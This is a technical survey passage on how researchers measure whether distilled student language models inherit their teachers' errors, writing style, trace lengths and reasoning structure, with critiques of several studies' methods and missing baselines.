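The factor h is the probability that two wrong answers from the other models to the same question match. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 and an h of 0.4, the expected value is about 3%, and the usual correction turns the observed 15% into 0.12. CAPA in effect sets h to 1/(K − 1). Tieman and Markou found that wrong answers from different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as 1/(K − 1) implies, so CAPA gave higher values than their measure for the same pairs of models. The two measures still ranked the pairs almost identically.

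Their study covered 38 models and ten benchmarks. To find out which pairs of models share errors, they collected the models' responses to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. They then measured how well pairs of responses compressed together, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. Texts that share patterns compress better together. Models whose responses shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant. The average correlation between dissimilarity of responses and shared errors was modest, at −0.22.

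Before those adjustments, chance-corrected wrong-answer agreement averaged 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 in the fifth with the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than the baseline predicted, so a value above zero for a teacher and its student is fairly weak evidence of distillation unless it exceeds the values for comparable pairs.

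When the student is much weaker than the teacher, as is often the case, most of the errors in the denominator of wrong-answer agreement are the student's own. Even if the student in the example repeated all 10 of the teacher's wrong answers, its wrong-answer agreement would be only 10/30. The share of the teacher's wrong answers that the student repeats, 5 of 10 in the example, is a more direct measure. The base student and the control student need the same calculation, since they will repeat some of these answers too. Inheriting more errors raises a student's agreement with its teacher and lowers its accuracy, which may be one reason why students with higher agreement tended to be less accurate in one of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments.

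### Planting an error in the teacher

Another way to identify inherited errors is to train the teacher to make a mistake that the student would almost never make on its own. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a model scores eight items, such as products that match a shopping query, and returns the scores as a list. They trained the teachers on examples in which a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh score. These teachers left out the last score in 19% to 22% of their responses. Before distillation, the students did so in at most 1 of 808 responses.

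The students then trained by on-policy distillation, some minimising the forward KL divergence, D(T‖S), and others the reverse, D(S‖T). The forward divergence weights each option by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for rarely doing something that the teacher often does. The reverse divergence weights each option by the student's own probability, so an option that the student almost never chooses has little effect on training. *ErrOPD* calculates that if the teacher ends the list early 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the forward divergence initially pushes the student towards the error about 50 times as strongly as the reverse. Both divergences reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly, so in theory they differ only in how quickly the student gets there.

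Training with the forward divergence raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points after 42 steps, across four model families. Training with the reverse divergence raised it by less than 0.05 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote, the usual method for reasoning models, raised it by 19 to 23 points, so those students copied the error about as often as the teacher made it.

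The students trained with the reverse divergence did learn other things from their teachers. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the weak push explained the difference by strengthening only that push, to match the forward divergence's at the point where the list could end early. The students then acquired the error in both pairs of models tested.

The reverse divergence delays such errors but does not reliably prevent them. After 210 training steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 students had come to make the error as often as the teacher, while the other 5 almost never made it. A Qwen3 student that already made the error in about 0.1% of its responses reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. A researcher who tested one student after a short run could easily conclude that the teacher's errors do not transfer. Measuring a starting rate as low as 0.1% also takes thousands of responses.

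A planted error gives unusually clear evidence of cause, because the researchers know where it came from and how often the student made it before. It may not be typical of the errors teachers make naturally, however. The experiments with a repeated item and with two errors in database queries gave similar results, but each of these errors also depended on a single choice. When Li, Jiang and colleagues planted a wrong identifier ten tokens long, students trained with the forward divergence learned to depart from the real identifiers but did not reproduce the teacher's wrong one. If longer mistakes generally transfer this way, counting identical wrong answers will miss part of what the student learned from the teacher.

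### Errors that teachers make naturally

*Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students repeat the mistakes a teacher makes when reasoning about images. For example, the teacher might describe formal suits as casual clothing and therefore choose a wrong answer. One language model looked for steps in the teacher's traces that contradicted the image and wrote corrections for them, and another checked the corrections.

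The student, a smaller model from the teacher's family, trained on geometry problems. The researchers then gave it different questions, mostly about charts, on which the teacher had made a verified mistake. They sorted the responses into three groups and did the same for a second student that had also learned to prefer corrected steps to the teacher's faulty ones:

| Student | Repeats the teacher's error | Otherwise wrong | Correct |
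|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 7.2% | 41.9% | 50.9% |
| Distillation with corrected steps | 3.6% | 43.7% | 52.7% |

The corrections halved the share of responses that repeated the teacher's error, but the share of correct responses rose by only 1.8 points, and the share of other wrong responses rose by the same amount. Copying therefore fell by more than accuracy rose, so either measure alone would have misstated the change in the other.

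The 7.2% is an uncertain estimate of how many errors the student inherited. It could be too low, because Li, Cao and colleagues detected repeated errors by matching words, which would miss the same mistake made in different words. It could also be too high, because a small model from the same family might misread some of these charts in the same way without learning from the teacher. Measuring how often this happens would require the base student's responses, but both students in the comparison had already been distilled.

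### When answers are hard to match

Each of these measures needs a rule for deciding whether two answers are the same. This is easy with lettered options, but if the teacher answers an open question with "0.75 hours" and the student with "45 minutes", a program that compares the text will count a disagreement. Grading programs often accept equivalent forms of the correct answer, but measuring shared errors also requires matching equivalent forms of wrong answers, which are not in the answer key.

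Tieman and Markou used different matching rules for multiple-choice, numerical and other short answers. They also separately counted answers their programs could not read. If a study counted those as wrong, two models with the same formatting fault would appear to share an error.

Open answers also change the chance correction. Goel and colleagues suggest assuming that two independent models never give the same wrong answer, so the expected agreement is the product of their accuracies. That estimate seems too low for many calculations, where a common slip leads to one particular number. In the earlier example of the leaking water tank, any model that leaves out the leak will answer 9.6 minutes. A baseline measured from other models, like Tieman and Markou's, accounts for such cases.

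For longer answers, researchers often ask a judge model whether a response is correct, which can hide inherited errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge without an answer key accepts the wrong answers it would have given. In Goel and colleagues' example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. The teacher and closely related models are therefore poor judges of a student, since they are likely to accept errors the student learned from the teacher.

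Models can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Suppose that in five attempts each, the teacher gives the correct answer three times and one wrong answer twice, while the student gives the correct answer once and the same wrong answer four times. If researchers keep only each model's most common answer, they will find no shared error, because the teacher's answer is right and the student's is wrong. Tieman and Markou would compare all 25 pairs of attempts, one from each model. Both models give the same wrong answer in 8 pairs, and at least one is wrong in 22, so the wrong-answer agreement is 8/22, or 36%.

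This teacher's answers vary between attempts, so even an exact copy of it would give the same answer only 52% of the time. It is therefore useful to measure how often the teacher agrees with itself when judging how closely a student matches it.

A single response generated by always choosing the most probable token may not show an error the student inherited. In *ErrOPD*, Qwen3 students learned to drop the last item of a list in a substantial share of their sampled responses. Their lists were still almost perfect when they always chose the most probable token, because ending the list early was never the most probable choice.

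## Does the student's reasoning resemble the teacher's in wording, style and length?

Two models almost never write the same trace, even though they often give the same answer, so anyone comparing traces has to decide which features matter. Surface features such as shared wording, phrases like "wait", and length are the easiest to measure, because a program can count them in thousands of traces without analyzing what the traces mean. Students usually pick up their teacher's style, but this is weak evidence that they reason in the same way.

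### Word overlap

A common measure of shared wording is BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation. It takes the student's single words, pairs of words, triples and runs of four, and finds the share of each that also appears in the teacher's text. The score combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

If a text is shorter than the teacher's, B lowers its score. Otherwise, B equals 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply them by 100.

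Suppose the teacher ends its solution to the earlier water-tank problem with "The tank gains 8 litres each minute, so it takes 12 minutes to fill." One student writes:

> The tank gains 8 litres each minute, so it takes 14 minutes to fill.

Another writes:

> Filling needs 12 minutes, because 8 litres stay in the tank every minute.

The first sentence is wrong, but its BLEU score is 0.78 because it shares 13 of its 14 words with the teacher's sentence, along with 11 of 13 word pairs, 9 of 12 three-word runs and 7 of 11 four-word runs. The second sentence is correct and gives the same argument as the teacher's, but it scores 0 because the two share no three-word run. A whole trace would rarely score 0, since some runs would match by chance. Valid paraphrase would still lower its score, though, and a wrong number would barely affect it.

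Ramesh and colleagues measured reasoning fidelity with BLEU, an overlap score. They distilled Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. The models wrote no reasoning on the eight common-sense tasks, so the overlap scores cover only six sets of mathematics problems and five sets of general instructions. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters taught one with 0.5 billion, overlap rose from 47.3 to 51.4 out of 100 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 55.4 to 59.8 on SingleEq, which contains simpler ones.

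The "before" scores come from a student that had already trained on mathematics solutions whose steps ChatGPT wrote. This student serves as a control, and the teacher's own contribution is about 4 points. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the larger models on the same solutions, so teacher and student had practised the same way of writing, which probably accounts for much of the overlap before distillation.

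Students with more overlap were not more accurate. On the six sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between BLEU and accuracy ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none was distinguishable from zero. Individual traces help explain this. In one, the student copied a number from the question as 37 instead of 33 but otherwise followed the teacher's steps, so it had high overlap and a wrong answer. In another, it calculated 28 × 4 as 56, which also led to a wrong answer despite high overlap. In a third, it reached the correct answer by steps quite unlike the teacher's.

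Embedding similarity is meant to cope better with paraphrase. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the researcher compares the lists. Ramesh and colleagues calculated this too, found a rank correlation of 0.97 with BLEU, and reported only BLEU. However, their p-value for that correlation, 10⁻⁹, is what about 15 pairs of scores would produce, so they probably correlated averages over whole tests. Two measures can rank students almost identically on average and still disagree about a particular trace, as they might on the paraphrase above.

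Both measures also count similarities that the question makes unavoidable. Any two solutions to the tank problem will mention litres, minutes and the number 8. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) deals with this by giving a judge model a reference trace and two candidates, and asking which candidate is more similar to the reference. The judge is told to consider the choice of method, the order of steps, phrasing and optional notation, and to ignore correctness and any numbers or terms that every solver would need.

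### Recognising the teacher from the student's style

Shared wording is good evidence of distillation only if it can pick out a student's real teacher from other models. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that similarity scores did this barely better than chance. They trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on text from each of five larger ones. Across these teachers, the scores' performance at identifying the right one averaged 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, when a student of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered science questions, its similarity to its teacher, based on word counts, was 0.54, compared with 0.56 for both a larger Llama model and Mixtral, a model from another company.

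Grammatical patterns identified the teacher better than plain similarity did. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The tank gains 8 litres" becomes determiner, noun, verb, number, noun. They trained a simple classifier on the most common four-tag sequences. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used sequences of actual words was often nearly as accurate, at 44% to 68%. Plain similarity may therefore fail mostly because it gives common words as much weight as distinctive ones.

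Another problem with raw similarity is that some models write in a way that is close to everyone's. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, correct for this by measuring how far the other candidate teachers are from each candidate:

score = (student's distance from the candidate − other models' average distance from it) / spread of those distances

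A low score means the student is closer to this candidate than unrelated models tend to be. The distances are based on grammatical patterns, excluding those that all the candidates use at similar rates.

Jang and colleagues applied the method to two Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and to twelve models that other developers had made by training those two further. The method attributed all fourteen to R1. It correctly found no such resemblance in the two Qwen models before distillation, so the students did not start out with it. Given a single prompt, the method attributed the twelve later models to R1 71% to 85% of the time, depending on the set of prompts. Ten of the twelve kept R1's style even after further training, mostly reinforcement learning, that used no new text from R1.

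The same study is a reason for caution about judge models. Jang and colleagues asked two judge models to name the teacher. The judges correctly identified it for 11 or 12 of the 12 later models on mathematics prompts, but for at most one on conversational prompts.

### Style without ability, and style as a help

A student can pick up its teacher's style closely enough that the teacher can be identified, but it may not pick up the teacher's ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), when many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claiming that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The researchers trained their own imitators, with up to 13 billion parameters, and asked crowd workers to compare the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which model had written which. The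 workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Tests of knowledge gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20% before training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and 15% afterwards. ChatGPT scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues explain the high ratings by style, which they measured directly:

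| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | A second answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column is the most useful part of this design, and later studies often lack it. ChatGPT's answers vary, so two of its answers to the same prompt overlap by only 49.2 points. The student's 42.5 is very close to that ceiling, but it might look like a poor imitation without the comparison.

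One pair of answers shows how raters could be misled. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitator both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitator's was completely wrong, and a reader who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to doubt it. When GPT-4 was used as a judge, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

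Some of the change in style may have little to do with ChatGPT. The LLaMA models were raw checkpoints, which often failed to follow instructions, and the study had no control student trained on another assistant's answers. The paper's general pessimism about imitation has also not held up for reasoning, where distilled students often become much more accurate. Even in 2023, training on 6,000 examples that resembled the factual questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%. But as the paper warned, a student can still come close to the ceiling on every measure of style while getting worse at the task.

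Style might also be part of what makes distillation work. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) searched about 17,000 successful R1 traces for phrases that signal a change of direction, which they call pivots. "Wait" signals that the model has noticed an error, "let me check" a check, "what if" a new approach, and "now I see how" an attempt to connect ideas. They then wrote a prompt that described these phrases and asked GPT-4o, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning, to use them in its solutions.

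Lippmann and Yang trained three students on R1's traces and on GPT-4o's imitations, with about 18,000 examples in each set. They also made a version of the imitations with wrong final answers, and a version of the R1 data with no traces at all. These are the students' scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Training data | Llama, 3 billion | Ministral, 8 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
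|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers without traces | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o's imitations | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| Imitations with wrong final answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |

For the two smaller students, training on the imitations worked nearly as well as training on the real traces, even though GPT-4o is much weaker than R1 on these problems (75.4% against 96.8%). Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer was still better than no training.

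The title *Style over Substance* overstates these results. GPT-4o's traces contained correct mathematics and pivots, because Lippmann and Yang kept only traces that reached the right answer. In the version with wrong answers, they changed the conclusion but kept the reasoning. They say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. Testing that would require another control student, trained on GPT-4o solutions of similar length in GPT-4o's ordinary style. Without it, the gains could come from the pivots, the extra length or training on 18,000 worked solutions.

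In the experiment, R1's traces contained 93.4 pivots on average, and GPT-4o's imitations contained 89.1. A student that often writes "wait" may therefore have learned the habit from R1 or from a different model that was following a template.

### Counting backtracking

Marker words are attractive because they seem to reflect the reasoning itself. A model that writes "wait" or "let me reconsider" may be reconsidering. The chemistry study described earlier, *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, tests this idea well because it fixed its list of phrases in advance and then checked what else changed when the counts changed.

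The list covers reversals ("wait", "scratch that"), revisions ("let me redo", "rather than") and alternatives ("another possibility", "on the other hand"). A program counts every match in the reasoning and divides by the length of the output, giving events per 1,000 tokens. The division matters because a longer trace has more chances to contain any phrase, and the base student's outputs averaged 3,934 tokens while the distilled student's reasoning averaged about 490.

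Distillation cut the student's rate from 11.9 to 0.27 events per 1,000 tokens, close to the training text's 0.23. The share of traces with at least one event fell from 100% to 12.6%, compared with 10.6% in the training text. The result doesn't depend only on the word "wait", since the base student still produced 6.2 events per 1,000 tokens when the count excluded it. Two further rounds of training on the student's own correct solutions raised the rate only to 0.33.

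The student clearly learned the style of its training text, but that text may not reflect how Kimi K3 usually reasons. The prompt specified 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings, such as "Mechanism" and "Reagent roles". It also included the correct product, so Kimi K3 had little reason to backtrack in its explanation. The researchers trained the student on this explanation and left out the private reasoning that Kimi K3 had done first.

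It is also doubtful that the phrases track real reconsideration. An instruction to consider alternatives before answering raised the distilled student's rate of these phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 but did not measurably change its accuracy. Nor did the student move from one molecular structure to another more often. It did so in 8.0% of traces without the instruction and 7.8% with it. This second measure is rough, because it is based on all the molecules extracted from each trace, and some were intermediate steps rather than proposed answers.

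The phrase list has not been checked against human labels, according to the study's appendix. Some matches must be false alarms, since "rather than" can describe a chemical reaction as well as a change of mind. Counts from different lists are also not comparable. Lippmann and Yang's list gives about 34 pivots per 1,000 tokens for R1, nearly three times the rate of the base student in the chemistry study, but it includes words such as "therefore", which appear in reasoning that never changes direction.

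### Length, on average and question by question

A good teacher of reasoning might be expected to pass on a sense of when to think for longer. Average length can't reveal whether it has. Here are invented trace lengths, in tokens, for four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 750 |
| Student A | 400 | 1,600 | 200 | 800 | 750 |
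| Student B | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 375 |

Student A's reasoning has the same distribution of lengths as the teacher's, but the correlation between the logarithms of their lengths is zero because student A doesn't tend to write more on the questions where the teacher does. Student B writes half as much as the teacher, but its correlation with the teacher is 1 because it writes more on the same questions. Only a question-by-question comparison shows this difference in where the students write more.

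Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* and found students that looked rather like Student A. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to someone who tries to copy the way people walk in another city, fails, and forgets how to walk normally. They tested R1, six students that DeepSeek had distilled from it, and an instruction-tuned model paired with each student. All of the models worked on about 450 problems in arithmetic, formal logic, relational reasoning and everyday judgements about causes.

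The students' reasoning was close to R1's in both average length and overall distribution of lengths. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) reports that distilled models of different sizes divide their text among kinds of reasoning in similar proportions, but those proportions are averages too.

For the item-wise comparison, Hu and colleagues took the logarithm of each trace's length and standardised it within each task, so that length was measured relative to other traces for the same type of problem. They then correlated each model's values with R1's. The average correlation was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models, which had not trained on R1's traces for this purpose.

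Hu and colleagues also compared trace lengths with the time people took on the same problems. R1's correlation with human times was 0.64, so it tended to write more on problems that took people longer. The correlation was 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models, although the students were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation taught the students to write at length like R1 but not to adjust length to when it is useful, and that it damaged whatever ability they had to do so before.

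The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. To show damage, a study must compare students with the models from which distillation started, and at least two of the six instruction-tuned models were not those. Jang and colleagues report that DeepSeek built its two smallest Qwen students from the raw Qwen2.5-Math checkpoints. Hu and colleagues compared them with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which had received additional training. They chose instruction-tuned models to separate learning to reason from learning to follow instructions, but in these two cases they compared models that had been trained separately from the same checkpoint.

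Hu and colleagues also measured length differently for the two groups. For R1 and its students, they counted only the tokens inside the tags that mark reasoning. For the instruction-tuned models, they added a request to think step by step and counted the entire response, including the final answer. Including the final answer would make the differences between questions look smaller if its length were fairly constant, and larger if it grew with the difficulty of the problem. Either effect could change a correlation by more than the 0.07 that separates the groups, and there is no way to tell which occurred without recounting every model's output in the same way.

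It is also unclear how high the students' correlation could have been. Hu and colleagues collected one trace per question at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable token, a setting that introduces its own distortions. If R1 wrote a second, sampled trace for every question, the lengths of its own two sets of traces would not correlate perfectly. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, two sets of answers from ChatGPT had a length correlation of only 0.67. That figure comes from varied chat prompts and doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that 0.32 should not be judged against a perfect correlation of 1.

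Variation between traces can even reverse the order of two groups. A standard result in statistics is that noise shrinks a correlation as follows:

observed = underlying · √(teacher's correlation with itself · student's correlation with itself)

In an invented example, R1's lengths correlate at 0.67 between two samples, those of the students, with their long, rambling traces, at 0.5, and those of the instruction-tuned models, with their shorter responses, at 0.8. The observed correlations with R1 would then correspond to underlying correlations of 0.55 for the students (observed 0.32) and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models (observed 0.39), so the students would resemble R1 slightly more.

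The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The difference between 0.32 and 0.39 has a p-value of 0.09, so it could easily be chance. For human times, the p-value is 0.011, but the test statistic that Hu and colleagues report fits a test with about 70 degrees of freedom, which is what twelve models on six tasks would give if each model-task pair counted as independent evidence. But there are only six students, and all of them learned from one teacher with one recipe. The study also had no control student trained on another model's long traces, so R1's influence can't be separated from that of long traces in general.

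Hu and colleagues report that students' output is about 2.44 times as long as the instruction-tuned models', whatever the difficulty of the problem. This is the most quotable result but probably the weakest. They fitted the number to average length divided by accuracy, not to length alone, so a model that writes 500 tokens and is right half the time counts the same as one that writes 1,000 tokens and is always right. The claim about difficulty also conflicts with their other results. If a student wrote 2.44 times as much on every question, the logarithm of every length would rise by the same amount, and its correlation with R1 or with people would not change. The correlations did differ, so distillation did not multiply length by a constant.

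Six students' reasoning had nearly the same average length as R1's and a similar length distribution, but there is no sign that the students had learned which questions R1 reasons about for longer. Comparing only average lengths would have made the imitation look successful.

Students can learn to match the teacher's length question by question, at least when the differences between questions are easy to see. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, the correlation between the imitators' response lengths and the teacher's rose from −0.11 to 0.62. But the difference in expected length is more obvious between an essay and a one-line factual answer than between two syllogisms. A stronger version of Hu and colleagues' experiment would sample several traces per question from every model, count tokens the same way for all of them, and measure how closely R1's own traces for the same question match each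 other. It would also start from the students' actual base models and add control students trained on another model's long traces.

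## Does the student's reasoning have the same structure as the teacher's?

Researchers turn each trace into a diagram to see whether a student breaks a problem into the same parts as its teacher, and how often it gives up on one approach and tries another. Word counts and trace lengths can't show either. To make and compare the diagrams, researchers split the text into steps, label what each step does, link the steps that build on one another, and calculate how similar two diagrams are. The splitting and labelling deserve as much attention as the final score, because doing either differently can change the score more than distillation does.

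### Cutting a trace into steps

Here is an invented trace for the earlier water-tank problem:

> The pump adds 10 litres a minute and the leak drains 2, so the tank gains 8. 96 ÷ 8 = 12, but I should check. 12 × 8 = 96. Wait, does the leak run the whole time? Yes. So the answer is 12 minutes.

The number of steps depends on the cutting rule:

| Cutting rule | Steps |
|---|---|
| One step per sentence | 6 |
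| A new step wherever the text starts doing a different job, even mid-sentence | 8 |
| One step per claim | 7 |
| A new step at phrases such as "wait" and "I should check" | 3 |
| Only substantial intermediate results | 2 |

Researchers have used all of these rules or similar ones. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* treats each sentence as a step. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split a sentence when its clauses have different functions, as in "96 ÷ 8 = 12, but I should check". Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), who study logic puzzles, treat each claim as a step, so one sentence can contain several. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, split a trace wherever a phrase from a list appears, to measure how much of the trace is review. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, count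 only substantial results as steps and merge minor algebra into them. Under their rule, the subtraction 10 − 2 might be too minor to count, which would leave one step.

Splitting a trace at phrases is risky in a study of distillation, because distillation often changes how much a student uses them. If the trace above had the same calculations but not "I should check" and "wait", splitting it this way would have given one step instead of three. A student could therefore seem to reason in more steps after distillation when it had only learned to use a few phrases.

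### Labelling the steps

Labels are useful only if different people would assign the same ones. Lee and colleagues tested this with a scheme of eight roles for steps, such as planning, reasoning, restating and reflecting, and 14 kinds of link between them. For example, one kind of link connects a result to a plan for checking it, and another connects a plan to the alternative that replaces it. Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces from a Qwen reasoning model, with two of them labelling each trace independently. Agreement was high. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.885 for roles and 0.919 for links. The labellers disagreed most often about whether a step was reasoning or something else. For instance, a sentence saying that the midpoint formula will give the coordinates of a point is partly an inference and partly a plan.

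These figures don't measure whether annotators would divide a trace into the same steps, because one researcher had already divided every trace and both annotators worked from that version. The annotators also belonged to the team that designed the scheme, so outsiders might agree less.

Labelling thousands of traces by hand would take too long, so language models do most of the labelling. The best models Lee and colleagues tried scored 0.865 against human labels for roles but only 0.646 for links, where 1 would mean no missed or false labels. The score for links rose to 0.869 when the researchers corrected a model's output instead of labelling from scratch, probably in part because accepting a plausible link is easier than coming up with the same one independently. GPT-5, the labeller chosen in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, matched human role labels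 on 86% of about 7,000 sentences. Comparisons based on roles therefore seem more trustworthy than those based on a graph of automatically labelled links.

### A tree and a sequence of moves

Zeng and colleagues developed a way to compare whole traces and applied it to distillation. They represent each trace as a tree of partial solutions and a sequence of moves around that tree.

The method is easiest to follow in the Game of 24, in which the solver uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8. A model adds 8 + 8 to get 16, adds 7 to get 23, and adds 4 to get 27, which is wrong. It returns to the start, divides 8 by 8 to get 1, subtracts that from 7 to get 6, and multiplies by 4 to get 24. Then it checks the solution against the original numbers.

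The root of the tree is the starting position, with no numbers combined. Every other node is a partial solution that builds on the node above it. This trace has two branches of three nodes each, so the tree has seven nodes, including the root. The moves are three calculations, a backtrack to the root, three more calculations, and two verification moves, one to the root and one back to the answer.

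To compare two trees, Zeng and colleagues find the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other:

tree similarity = 1 − (insertions and deletions) / (nodes in the larger tree)

If one tree has 5 nodes, the other has 8, and three insertions turn the first into the second, the similarity is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. This is the highest score that trees of these sizes can get, since turning the smaller into the larger always takes at least three insertions. A student that writes out more intermediate results than its teacher will therefore score lower even if it follows the same plan. But any two traces without branches score 1 if they have the same number of nodes, even if they solve different problems.

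The comparison of moves uses a table of how likely each kind of move is to follow each other kind. In the example, another calculation follows a calculation four times, a backtrack once and a verification once. If P and P′ are the tables for two traces and M is their average, then

move similarity = 1 − ½ · D(P‖M) − ½ · D(P′‖M)

D is the KL divergence, so the score is 1 when the tables are identical.

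### Changes after distillation

Zeng and colleagues compared R1's traces with those of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, before and after distillation from R1. These are the average similarities to R1:

| Measure and test | Base student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Tree similarity, MATH-500 | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| Tree similarity, Game of 24 | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Move similarity, MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.878 |
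| Move similarity, Game of 24 | 0.873 | 0.905 |

All four measures rose, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that distilled models inherit their teachers' reasoning behaviour. The evidence is much better for some of these measures than for others.

The smallest gain, 0.013 for trees on MATH-500, is hard to distinguish from errors in converting the traces. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the traces into trees and moves, and people who checked its work on MATH-500 found mistakes in about one trace in five. In a tree of 8 nodes, one extra node changes the similarity by up to 0.125, so a gain of 0.013 is equivalent to one node in about one trace in ten.

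Gemini's mistakes in converting traces to trees may not be random, so we can't assume they mostly cancel out over a whole test. R1 and the distilled student both write long, winding traces, which are probably harder to convert than the base student's shorter ones. If Gemini tends to add a false branch whenever a trace contains "alternatively", for example, the trees will make R1's reasoning and the distilled student's look more alike than they are.

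The choice of converter also matters. Zeng and colleagues tested two on 82 Game of 24 traces for which they knew the correct trees and moves. Gemini's output had an average similarity to the correct answers of 0.943 for trees and 0.940 for moves, compared with 0.867 and 0.672 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The difference of 0.268 for moves is more than twice the largest gain from distillation. However, Gemini had also drafted the text of those 82 traces, which may have given it an advantage.

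Results from a larger student also cast doubt on whether the trees changed much on MATH-500. After distillation, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student's trees on MATH-500 were more similar to the base student's (0.745) than to R1's (0.716). On the Game of 24, they were more similar to R1's (0.435) than to the base student's (0.294). This may be because most MATH-500 problems have only one or two natural solution paths, while trying many combinations helps in the Game of 24, and the student could have learned that habit from R1.

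The results for moves are more consistent. Both distilled students were closer to R1 than to their base students on both tests. But models can also pick up these moves from examples in a prompt, without any training. Zeng and colleagues put up to three of R1's solutions to other problems in the prompts of two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With more examples, the models' moves became more similar to R1's, but tree similarity on MATH-500 showed no clear trend. So a student that checks its work and changes direction as often as R1 may have learned little about how R1 divides up a problem.

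### The missing baselines

As with answers and lengths, these similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how much R1's reasoning varies when it attempts the same question more than once. The distillation experiment did not measure this, because it used one trace per question from each model. A model's reasoning structure can vary a lot between attempts. Berdoz and colleagues show two traces that one Qwen model wrote for the same logic puzzle. Both reach the correct solution, but one graph is a compact chain of deductions, while the other is wide, with many intertwined claims.

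The experiment also had no control student trained on another reasoning model's traces. The figures in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* allow a rough substitute. They give the share of text that each model spent on eight roles, such as analysing, exploring, calculating and verifying, across 100 difficult mathematics problems. From these shares, it is easy to work out how much of a model's text would need a different role to match R1's proportions:

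| Model | Student of R1? | Text that would need a different role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, an ordinary model | No | 24.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 7.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 6.8% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | No | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3-32B in reasoning mode | No | 5.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | No | 5.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter student's mix of roles is much closer to R1's than Qwen-2.5-32B's is, but two reasoning models that were not among R1's students match R1's mix more closely than any of the students do. The most likely explanation is that training a model to write long reasoning, by any method, produces roughly this mix.

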